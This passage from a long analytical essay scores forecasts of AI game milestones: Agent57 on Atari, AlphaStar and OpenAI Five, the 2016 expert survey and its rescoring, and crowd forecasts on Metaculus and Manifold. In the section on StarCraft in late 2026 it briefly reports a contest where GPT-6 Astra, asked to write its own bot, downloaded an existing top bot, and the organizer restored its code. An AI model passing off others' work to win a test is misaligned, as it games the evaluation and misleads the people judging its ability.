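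For at least 49 of the games, the human scores seemed to come from a professional tester, as the survey question required. But the tester had practised each game for only about two hours, then played about twenty rounds of at most five minutes each. Grace easily found higher human scores online. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) replaced the tester's scores with human world records, and Rainbow's median score fell to about 4%, with Rainbow beating the record in only two games. Agent57 was much stronger than Rainbow, but passing the tester in every game did not make it better than the best humans. The survey question did not require beating the best humans, so this objection affects how impressive the milestone was, not whether Agent57 reached it.

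Grace also thought that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge under any likely meaning of the phrase, though she was less sure how specialists would understand it. The same program learned each game from the screen and score, using the same settings.

The word "all" was harder to satisfy, because there are hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Grace pointed out that Bellemare and colleagues had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 games that met basic conditions such as having a single-player mode, which makes the results good evidence about the rest. If Agent57 would have failed in six of the 123, a random choice of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that researchers had not adapted their methods to the test games, but they had worked on those games for eight years. Grace considered this possibility but doubted that other games would have taken a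 good laboratory more than an extra year. The survey's definition of feasibility allows a year's work, so she concluded that the "all" requirement was probably satisfied too.

She knew of no other problems with the result, but suggested waiting a few weeks in case someone found one. Overall, she thought the milestone was more likely than not already feasible.

Her case is convincing, mainly because the survey asked about feasibility, not about a demonstration on every game ever released. The median respondent expected a ten-year wait, and the actual wait was at most about four years, for an error ratio of 0.4 or less. The survey question gave Frostbite as an example of a game that DQN had struggled with because it requires planning. So experts knew that the hardest games would decide the date, and still expected AI to need until 2026 to master them. Brundage had expected the most notorious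 of them to be beaten within a year, and was wrong by about five months.

The survey result is less reliable than its round dates suggest, because each version of the Atari question had only about 20 respondents and only one version asked for the date of a 10% chance. Grace advised waiting for more of the survey's milestones to resolve before drawing conclusions about the experts' other forecasts.

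## StarCraft II and the wording of a milestone

Brundage and Grace both had to decide after the fact what an Atari forecast had meant. For StarCraft II, the same kind of decision changes the milestone's date by years. Under one wording, AI reached the milestone in December 2018, while under another, no AI has publicly reached it yet.

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually between two players. Each gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's base, but can see only the areas near their own units. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, need different strategies, so most professionals specialize in one. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the program of that name, a player has about 10²⁶ legal actions at every step, compared with about 250 in Go.

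### AlphaStar's matches

DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced a joint project in November 2016. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from recorded games, which made it roughly as good as a middling human player. DeepMind then made many copies, called agents, and had them play each other in a league for 14 days, during which some agents played the equivalent of 200 years. DeepMind gave each agent its own goal, such as beating one particular rival or building more of one type of unit. This kept their strategies varied, which matters because no single strategy in StarCraft beats all the others.

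People outside DeepMind could not tell how close it was to success. At a Blizzard convention on 3 November 2018, someone asked the researcher Oriol Vinyals whether people could play against the program that day. Vinyals replied that it was "still a bit early in the research" (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). AlphaStar played its first professional opponent less than six weeks later.

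- On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0 in private.
- On 19 December it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0, also in private.
- On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced both results. The same day, MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do.
- From July 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European ladder, an online ranking. In October DeepMind reported that it had reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races and stood above 99.8% of ranked players.
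- In November 2019 it played a few informal games against Joona Sotala, known as Serral, the 2018 world champion, and won most of them.

These events give a different date for each wording of the milestone.

| Wording | Date |
|---|---|
| A program beats a professional | 12 December 2018 |
| A program beats a professional playing his usual race | 19 December 2018 |
| The public learns that a program has beaten a professional | 24 January 2019 |
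| A program reaches Grandmaster with a camera and limited speed | by October 2019 |
| A program beats the best players at least half the time, using video of the screen | not yet demonstrated |

The first two dates differ because TLO, who normally played Zerg, had to play Protoss against AlphaStar. He had practised about a hundred games as Protoss and called his level "not pro level", though still very high (Synced, 2019). MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. A plain question about beating "a top professional" is therefore best dated to MaNa's match, which DeepMind also cited when it called AlphaStar the first AI to do this.

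### Brundage's forecast and bet

In January 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He wrote that he didn't know how best to measure this, because such a match could take many forms. By January 2018, he had turned the forecast into a bet.

AlphaStar beat TLO 19 days before the deadline and MaNa 12 days before it, but DeepMind announced the results 24 days after it. The side backing AI therefore won if the bet was about what happened, but lost if it required public evidence by the deadline. Brundage did not give the terms in his review, so we can't tell from it who won. He wrote that the milestone hadn't been reached "at least based on public information", which suggests that he distinguished the event from the news of it. DeepMind had already kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret for three months, so the two sides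 had good reason to specify which date would count.

The answer doesn't affect the forecast's score, since a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 either way. Treated as a median date, the end of 2018 was almost exactly right, with an error ratio of 0.98 for the MaNa match and 1.03 for the announcement. Brundage had some luck, since he chose the prediction partly because it was more interesting than his others.

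*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) calls the general problem "close-call counterfactuals". In its example, an event happens one week after the deadline, and a forecaster who gave it a high probability gets a bad score, although most people would say she was nearly right. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their survey of AI researchers by fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers, as Grace and colleagues had done. A curve would have helped Brundage too, but the two sides of a bet still have to agree on which date to look up.

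### Was it a fair match?

Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute, and a program that gives them faster can win battles without planning better. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

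Korzekwa showed why the averages were misleading. In the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar peaked at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which had little effect. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when nearly every action was a precise order.

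Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Excluding surplus clicks and commands unrelated to the fighting, he found no clear case of a player exceeding 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. In its five games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions a minute for five seconds of combat 14 times, and over 500 six times. These figures are rough, because Korzekwa judged by eye when players were fighting and was not an expert at the game, but the gap is wide enough to support his view that speed substantially influenced the result.

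In its ten private games, AlphaStar also received a list of every visible unit on the whole map, while its opponents could look at only one screen at a time. DeepMind removed this advantage for the live game, which MaNa won by exploiting an obvious failure in how AlphaStar managed its units.

DeepMind considered the camera a minor handicap because, in internal tests, the version that used it was almost as strong as the version that didn't. But the camera version had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa noted that the agents TLO faced, which had trained for about as long, lost 94% of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa. He suspected that the short training and the camera explained most of the loss, but he couldn't rule out that every agent had weaknesses a good player would soon find. In December, MaNa had little chance to find them because he faced a different agent in every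 game.

DeepMind said the matches were played "without any game restrictions", but every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. David Churchill, a computer scientist who works on StarCraft programs, told Smithsonian Magazine that AlphaStar had to train on each new map, while people adapt much more quickly.

Most of these complaints no longer applied to the ladder games. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and in the recordings Korzekwa looked at, its speed peaked at about 380 actions a minute, outside combat. It still made mistakes that skilled people almost never make, such as blocking itself into its own base with buildings. Korzekwa estimated in September 2019 that it was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. His estimate is further evidence that speed and the wider view had helped AlphaStar in December, although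 DeepMind may have changed other things too.

Experts described the final 2019 result very differently. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game for another couple of years. Churchill thought AlphaStar had reached the level of the weaker professionals, whom he compared to "benchwarmers in the NBA". Experts would therefore not have agreed on the answer to a forecasting question whose only criterion was "superhuman" play.

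### The survey's StarCraft milestone

The condition in the 2016 expert survey was much harder. AI had to be able to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The median answers were a 10% chance of this being feasible by 2018, 50% by 2021 and 90% by 2026.

Even with a camera view, AlphaStar received data about the units on its screen rather than the image. Korzekwa therefore treated the milestone as unresolved in 2019, though people who knew more about machine learning had given him the impression that learning from the image was feasible.

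In February 2023 a reviewer scoring the survey's forecasts counted the milestone as reached. A reader objected that AlphaStar had outranked 99.8% of players but had not beaten the champions, and said he had seen no progress since. The reviewer replied that "the best human players" could mean professionals in general, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, but probably meant the very best. He didn't think the games against Serral were enough, because Serral had played under heavy restrictions. In March he changed his verdict to "not reached".

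The Serral games would be weak evidence even without the restrictions. Accounts differ on whether AlphaStar won four games out of five or two out of three. A program exactly as good as Serral would have a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a 50% chance of winning at least two out of three.

Another reader thought either verdict was reasonable. The survey had set no speed limit, but DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down. He argued that at full speed it could probably beat anyone, and he saw no reason why DeepMind couldn't train a second network to turn the screen image into the data AlphaStar needed.

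This is a strong argument, because the survey asked about feasibility, while the reviewer counted only public demonstrations. If the milestone was feasible by the end of 2019, the error ratio is 3.5 / 5, or 0.7. If it has to be demonstrated, it still hasn't been met as of December 2026, so the error ratio is at least 10.5 / 5, or 2.1, and even the researchers' 90% date has passed. The end of 2019 may be too early, given the mistakes AlphaStar was still making on the ladder. But it would be surprising if a leading lab still needed more than a year to reach the milestone in 2026.

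The reviewer's change of mind did not affect the researchers' Brier score for this milestone. He had rounded their forecast to 50%, so it scored 0.25 whether he judged the milestone met or unmet. Brundage's forecast also scored 0.25 either way.

Korzekwa's own informal survey, from early 2019, avoided the problem of feasibility by asking friends and colleagues when they would see a public demonstration of a program that used only the screen image, played at human speed and was clearly better than the best humans. The median of about 20 answers was two years. Nearly eight years later, that forecast is also unresolved, with an error ratio of at least 3.9. The same people had said AlphaStar's wins came roughly when they expected, so they do not seem to have been too optimistic about StarCraft in general. They were predicting a public demonstration, however, and DeepMind largely moved on to other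 work after 2019.

### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

At about the same time, OpenAI was developing OpenAI Five to play another commercial game, Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero chosen from more than a hundred. OpenAI Five used a neural network for each of its five heroes and learned by playing against itself. Like AlphaStar, it received data from the game instead of the screen image.

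OpenAI limited which parts of Dota 2 the teams could use. The first version of its system, in June 2018, could play only five heroes, and both teams had to use the same ones. In early August, with 18 heroes available, it beat a team of mostly former professionals. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main annual tournament, one to the Brazilian professional team paiN Gaming and the other to a team of Chinese stars.

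On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in public. The players could choose from only 17 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control extra units. OpenAI then let anyone play against the program for a few days. The program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but 29 teams beat it at least once.

"Beats the world champions at Dota 2" was therefore true in April 2019 if the restrictions are acceptable. If the question required the full game, it is still open, because OpenAI retired the program without lifting the restrictions. AlphaStar, by contrast, ended up playing the full game of StarCraft II with all three races, but never played the world champion in a formal match.

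### StarCraft in late 2026

No lab is known to have met the survey's StarCraft condition in public. StarSkirmish, the contest that made news in October 2026, doesn't test that condition. In it, language models write programs, called bots, that play StarCraft: Brood War, a 1998 expansion of the original game. Each model has an hour to write its bot in C++, and the bot then plays by itself. The bots play Protoss on one of three maps, against each other and against bots written by expert programmers.

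According to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026), no model-written bot had yet overtaken the best human-written one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had come closest, sharing second place. During a contest that included the human-written bot Pluto, Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the best bots ever written, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let Astra continue.

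Astra's bot then beat all the other high-level bots except Pluto. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft* (2026) reported that, two days after the restoration, McPheeters asked online whether Astra could avoid losing 0–1000, and later answered that it could not. The opponent was presumably Pluto.

These results don't resolve a question about beating human players, because the bots played only other bots. A question about when a model will write the best StarCraft bot would need different criteria, which should specify how long the model has to write the bot and whether it may reuse other people's code. Otherwise, a bot built on Stardust might win without showing that the model can write a good one itself.

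## The 2016 expert survey and its eight game milestones

The disputed Atari and StarCraft milestones both come from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which included eight game milestones. Like the forecasts in the Dutch lists of board games, these eight were made together and share one definition of success, so they make a natural set to score. They also include probabilities, which the Dutch lists lacked.

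### How the survey worked

Katja Grace and four colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Grace and colleagues found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country, though the two groups could still have held different views.

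The survey took about 12 minutes and covered much more than games. Each respondent saw four of its 32 milestones, chosen at random, so a computer vision specialist might have had to predict when AI would win at poker. The number of answers per game milestone ranged from 24 (StarCraft) to 44 (playing a random new game). The survey defined "feasible" in terms of what the best-resourced labs could do.

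Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. To combine the two sets of answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves for each milestone, and took the date at which the average reached 50%.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the full questions and the median answers. The table gives all figures in years from mid-2016. The 10%, 50% and 90% columns come from the respondents who named years, and the last column combines everyone's answers.

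| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, all answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 17.6 |
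| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8.8 |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12.4 |
| Explain a program's moves in any game it plays well | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10.2 |

Every date in the 50% column has now passed, the last three in mid-2026. The combined dates for the random game (late 2028) and Go (early 2034) are still in the future.

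### What has happened since

Poker is the clearest success. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. One of them was a former World Series champion, according to *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay on the surveys. Three judges agreed that this met the milestone.

Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with equal stacks of chips, while in a tournament the stacks vary and players are knocked out. A strict reader could object to this difference, but the milestone required play good enough to win, not an actual title, which also takes a lot of luck. Pluribus appeared a few weeks after the three-year median date, but since "feasible" allows a year of work, the milestone was almost certainly feasible by that date.

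Explaining moves is the other success. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's forecasts, counted it as met, and Alexander dated it to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. An explanation only had to feel concise and complete to a layman, so a chatbot could succeed with a convincing account that had little to do with how the program had chosen its move.

Levermore judged the other six unmet in February 2023, but two of these verdicts are disputed. Agent57 had probably made the all-Atari milestone feasible by 2020, and the StarCraft verdict depends on whether the milestone must have been demonstrated or only be feasible.

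The nearest well-known result to the 20-minute Atari milestone is from EfficientZero, a 2021 program that passed the human tester's score in at least half of 26 games after two hours of play on each. That is six times the play the milestone allows, but the tester was better than a novice, so the milestone may have been close.

Grace and colleagues estimated that the Go player Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had played about 100 million against itself. No program is known to have beaten the best Go players after training on as few games as Lee had played. Nor has any lab publicly shown a program reaching novice-level play within ten minutes on randomly chosen computer games. Language models now play some commercial games, but testers usually choose the games, whereas the survey specified a random choice that included difficult ones.

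### Angry Birds

Respondents expected Angry Birds to be among the first milestones reached. The player tries to destroy towers of blocks efficiently by firing birds from a catapult. Unlike a chess program, which can list every legal move and its exact result, an Angry Birds program has to pick an angle from a continuous range, estimate how the blocks will collapse, and then deal with whatever is left standing. The milestone also required playing new levels, so a program couldn't memorize good shots.

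The survey question referred to AIBIRDS, a regular contest for Angry Birds programs whose long-term goal is to beat the best human players. Researchers were already testing such programs against people in 2012, when 16 contestants had five weeks to write a program for a contest in Sydney. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine* reported that the humans won.

People were still unbeaten at Angry Birds in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. Two years later BamBirds won the contest between programs, but Wolter wrote in *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* that it would still take some time to beat human champions. BamBirds later lost a final to Agent X, whose author, Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University, had started from BamBirds' code and fixed a weakness in it. The University of Bamberg's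 *BamBirds are vice champions* reported that result before the 2022 contest.

The organizers, quoted in *Angry AI Birds*, wrote that none of the best programs came close to good human players. Most programs looked for a good shot with the current bird and didn't plan ahead. Machine learning had mostly failed, and no program based on deep learning had reached a semi-final.

Levermore and Alexander still counted the milestone as unmet in 2023, and no program is known to have beaten the best players since. The error ratio, measured by public demonstration, is therefore at least 10.5 / 4, or 2.6. But the contest results are several years old and are weak evidence of what is feasible in 2026. The teams in these reports came from universities, and a leading lab could probably now reach the milestone within a year.

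It is harder to argue that the milestone was feasible by mid-2020, the median date. Several teams had worked on the problem for years, and their programs were still well behind good players. In 2020 Grace noted that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, so the forecast may have encouraged people to try. But no large lab is known to have tried, and the survey defined feasibility by what the best-resourced labs could do.

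### How many arrived on time

If the forecasts were well calibrated, about 10% of the milestones should have been feasible by their 10% dates, half by their median dates, and 90% by their 90% dates. The table's strict count of successes includes only poker and explaining moves. The generous count adds all Atari games, from March 2020, and StarCraft, from the end of 2019.

| Forecast date | How many have passed | Successes expected by then | Strict count | Generous count |
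|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 2 |

The counts for the 10% dates are what a calibrated forecaster would expect. At the median dates, the generous count matches the expected number exactly. The strict count is low, but not alarmingly so, because if the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would still see two or fewer of the eight reached by their median dates 14% of the time.

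The 90% dates look much worse. Those for poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari milestone have all passed, and only poker was clearly met in time. If the milestones were independent and each had a 90% chance of being met in time, one or none of the four would be met 0.4% of the time. On the generous count, the comparable figure is 5%, for two or fewer. Respondents therefore gave reasonable central dates for the games but were too sure that the easiest milestones would be reached soon.

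The milestones were not really independent, because large labs lost interest in several of these games at about the same time. This makes the result less surprising, but a forecaster could have allowed for it by setting the 90% date much further from the median.

### Levermore's score

Levermore scored all 32 milestones, not just the games, about six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition of "feasible" included a year of work, he compared what labs had publicly done by then with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

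He rounded each forecast down to the last probability that respondents had dated. For example, Angry Birds had a 50% date at four years and a 90% date at six, so he used 50%. If even the 10% date was still to come, he used 10%. He then calculated a Brier score. Applied to the eight game milestones, his method gives these results:

| Milestone | Probability used | Met by February 2023? | Squared gap |
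|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| Angry Birds | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| StarCraft | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| Go from few games | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| All Atari games | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| Random new game | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| Explaining moves | 10% | yes | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.60, for a Brier score of 0.20. That is better than always saying 50%, but it depends heavily on whether two milestones are judged to have been met. If Agent57 met the all-Atari milestone, the score rises to 0.30. If instead the milestone for explaining moves was not met, the score falls to 0.10.

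In an edit to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore revised his verdicts on StarCraft and on the milestone for explaining moves. The revision on explaining moves changed the score for all 32 milestones from 0.19 to 0.21, and the StarCraft verdict did not affect it.

His rounding helped the experts on the games, although he thought it was unfair to them. Drawing straight lines between the dated probabilities instead gives Angry Birds an 80% chance rather than 50%, and raises the Brier score for the eight games from 0.20 to 0.26.

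Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about the overall pace of progress, though AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. He counted 10 milestones as met, with a range of 7 to 15 to allow for doubtful cases, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He also tested whether earlier or later dates would have scored better. Multiplying every forecast wait by 1.5 worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 in either direction made it worse.

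This is good evidence about the overall pace, but weaker evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first. Nine successes out of 32 is an average chance of 28%. Someone who gave every milestone that chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts did with separate forecasts.

Levermore tried to test the experts' knowledge of individual milestones by randomly shuffling their forecasts among them. The score rose to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, so the forecasts contained only a little information about the order of the milestones.

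### The effect of asking differently

Levermore used only the answers from respondents who had named years. The others had given the probability of reaching a milestone within ten years, a period that was still running when he wrote and ended in mid-2026. If respondents had consistent beliefs, both groups' answers should imply roughly the same chance of reaching a milestone by that date.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years, from named years | Chance within ten years, asked directly |
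|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | over 90% | 70% |
| Angry Birds | over 90% | 90% |
| StarCraft | 90% | 70% |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 90% | 40% |
| Go from few games | about 55% | 10% |
| All Atari games | 50% | 50% |
| Random new game | 50% | 25% |
| Explaining moves | 50% | 30% |

This is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by a change in wording that shouldn't matter. It is largest for Atari after 20 minutes, where people gave the same date a 90% chance under one wording and a 40% chance under the other. For Go, people who named years thought the milestone more likely than not within ten years, while those who gave probabilities thought it very unlikely. Different people answered each wording, and StarCraft got only about a dozen answers under each, so chance may explain some of the difference. But Grace and colleagues found framing effects in all their date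 questions.

Levermore thought they had overstated how consistent the effect was. In a sample of ten milestones, he found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, similar forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. Of the eight game milestones, only the one covering all Atari games had the same forecast with both ways of asking, and none had a clearly earlier forecast when people stated probabilities.

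The direct answers can now be scored without rounding. They add up to 3.85 expected successes, compared with two on the strict count and four on the generous one. Their Brier score is 0.30 on the strict count and 0.25 if StarCraft was feasible. The all-Atari verdict doesn't affect the score, because the forecast was 50%. If Angry Birds was also feasible by mid-2026, the score falls to 0.15, so the verdict on the experts depends largely on a game that no leading lab is known to have attempted. An Angry Birds demonstration before mid-2027 would help settle the matter, since it would suggest that the milestone was feasible a year earlier.

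For the same ten-year date, the chances implied by the years people named score 0.44 on the strict count and 0.34 if StarCraft counts. Asking for probabilities therefore seems to have worked better for these games, because it made people less confident. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which wording is more accurate and averaged the results from both.

### The 2022 repeat and Alexander's objection

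AI Impacts ran the survey again from June to August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all of the questions were identical, and the surveyed researchers again came from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. A 2019 survey recontacted some of the 2016 respondents but changed many of the questions, so the 2022 survey is a better comparison.

Alexander was at first as impressed by the 2016 forecasts as Levermore was. By his count, six milestones came later than their median dates and six came earlier, and only Angry Birds missed its 90% date. He changed his mind when the survey was repeated in 2022, because the median respondent expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although Pluribus had already won at poker in 2019.

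Respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder, since nobody expects a survey to ask about something that has already happened. Alexander answered this defence with milestones that were still open when the survey ended but that ChatGPT reached about three months later. Respondents had expected to wait between four and ten years for five of these. They had expected to wait nine years for explaining moves, the only game milestone reached at that time. That gives an error ratio of about 0.03, an even larger error than Coulom's for Go.

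Alexander also compared the dates in the two surveys, which were six years apart, and found that the median date over all 32 milestones had slid forward by three years. He suspected that many respondents were giving whatever wait sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, such as three years for an easy task and five to ten for a medium one. If so, they would keep giving similar waits whatever happened, and some would eventually look prescient.

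The median forecast dates for the eight game milestones typically moved back almost as fast as time passed, with a median shift of 5.5 years over the six years between surveys. Respondents in both surveys put the 20-minute Atari milestone five years away and the random game ten years away. The expected wait increased from 8.5 to ten years for Go and from three to five years for poker. For Angry Birds it fell from four years to two, making it the milestone that respondents to the later survey expected soonest.

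But pushing a forecast back can be reasonable, since a constant hazard rate implies a later date for as long as nobody succeeds. Most of the game milestones had not been publicly demonstrated by mid-2022, so the later dates were sensible, though Alexander's explanation would also predict them. The poker forecast is better evidence for his view, because a forecaster who was following events would have known that AI had already reached that milestone.

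Levermore's scores and Alexander's objection are compatible. The 2016 respondents were roughly right about how many milestones would be reached in the first few years, but their dates for individual milestones were much less reliable. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the actual order. A forecaster could reasonably use such a survey to estimate how many of a group of milestones will be reached within ten years, but should give little weight to its date for any one game.

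### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again from 5 to 24 October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals took part, and each milestone received about 250 estimates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that forecasts had moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original milestones and later for 11. On average, forecasts moved one year earlier.

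Little of this change concerned games. Among respondents who named years, the 50% forecast had no statistically significant change from 2022 for any of the eight game milestones. The forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The framing effect also persisted in the larger sample. For the every-task milestone, respondents who named years gave a 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities implied one 34 years away.

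The researchers again included milestones that AI had already reached, such as poker, so that the surveys would stay comparable. They also added a question about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. This was a stricter standard than the 2016 milestone about explaining moves, which required only an explanation that satisfied a layman. Many of these respondents might have judged that milestone unmet if it had required the true reasons.

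The journal version of these results came out in October 2025, two years after respondents gave their answers. As of December 2026, the forecasts are more than three years old and may no longer reflect what AI researchers think.

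## Crowd forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting websites let people change their forecasts at any time, whereas survey respondents answer only once. Crowd forecasts about games still often go out of date, because few people take part and many of them rarely come back.

### How the two sites combine forecasts

On a Metaculus date question, each user draws a probability curve over a range of dates. She can combine up to five bell-shaped curves, such as one for quick success and one for a long delay, and weight each one. If the range has an open end, she can also put probability on dates beyond it. Metaculus combines everyone's forecasts into a *Community Prediction*, which gives more weight to recent forecasts. It shows the median date and the two *quartiles*, the dates by which the crowd gives the milestone a 25% and a 75% chance. A user can withdraw or reaffirm her forecast, and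 if she does neither, it normally continues to count.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money (mana). Traders buy shares in "yes" or "no", and the price serves as the probability. Someone who thinks 50% is too low can buy "yes", which raises the price, and she profits if the answer is "yes". Traders with more mana can move the price more, whereas wealth doesn't affect a forecaster's influence on Metaculus. A Manifold market with a deadline gives only the probability that the event will happen by that date, while a Metaculus date question gives the whole cumulative probability curve.

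### Stale forecasts

The Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will need less than 30 minutes to learn the game. That is 108,000 frames, compared with the 90 billion that Agent57 used. In August 2025 the 61 forecasters' median date was 28 February 2026 and their lower quartile was 27 March 2025, so they gave more than a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Most of this probability likely came from people who had not updated their forecasts, though a few may have thought that someone had succeeded unnoticed.

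Ruling out the past dates makes a large difference. Straight lines between the quartiles put about 35% of the curve before mid-August 2025. The median of what remains is the date when the curve reaches

35% + (65% / 2) = 67.5%

which is in February 2027, a year later than the published median. The table applies the same correction at three dates.

| Source and date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Published median | Median without past dates |
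|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 58 | 4 August 2024 | 27 July 2025 | May 2026 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 61 | 27 March 2025 | 28 February 2026 | February 2027 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 62 | 26 April 2025 | 29 April 2026 | March 2027 |

The published median was five to eight months away each time. All three dates have passed, and no program is known to have met the condition. About 63% of the probability in the November 2025 curve fell before December 2026.

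In July 2017, Metaculus user Anthony (2017) posted an older question about the same game, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* It closed to new forecasts in August 2018, when the 90 forecasters' median was June 2019, ten months away. The question was still unresolved in November 2025. If nobody had met its criteria by then, the error ratio was at least 8.7.

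The crowd's Angry Birds forecast has the same problem. Its median date was 31 January 2026 in October 2025 and 18 July 2026 a month later. The November forecast, from 41 forecasters, had a lower quartile six months in the past, so at least a quarter of its probability was on dates that had already passed. Excluding those dates would have moved the median to July 2027. The July 2026 date also passed with no known win over the best human players.

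### Small crowds

Portal 2 is a puzzle game in which the player makes linked openings in walls and floors. Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) asks about a win on the first run. In January 2025 its 17 forecasters had a median of 10 September 2028. The forecasters, median and quartiles were the same in June, and giving more weight to recent forecasts makes no difference if nobody updates.

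By October an 18th forecaster had joined, and the Metaculus median had moved more than ten months later, to 30 July 2029. In November, still with 18 forecasters, it moved back to 19 May 2029. An outsider can't tell whether these changes reflected new evidence or one or two people's opinions. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the first Portal game in 24 hours, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. This is a good reason to expect an earlier date for the sequel than the 2025 forecasts gave, though it doesn't resolve the question.

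The median can jump more when fewer people forecast. In November 2025, a question about another puzzle game, The Talos Principle, had seven forecasters and a median of July 2036, two and a half years later than the previous month's median.

Metaculus' *When will AI complete a campaign of a WarioWare game?* (2025), about a series made up of challenges that last a few seconds, had only four forecasters in July 2025. Their median was 4 August 2026. Suppose these four were a random sample of the site's users. The chance that all four would name dates on the same side of the median for the whole site is

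2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

For 18 people, the probability is about 1 in 131,000. The four forecasters were probably not a random sample, since people who choose to forecast WarioWare may share an interest in games or optimism about AI. A larger crowd reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove a bias that most of its members share.

### A market on randomly selected games

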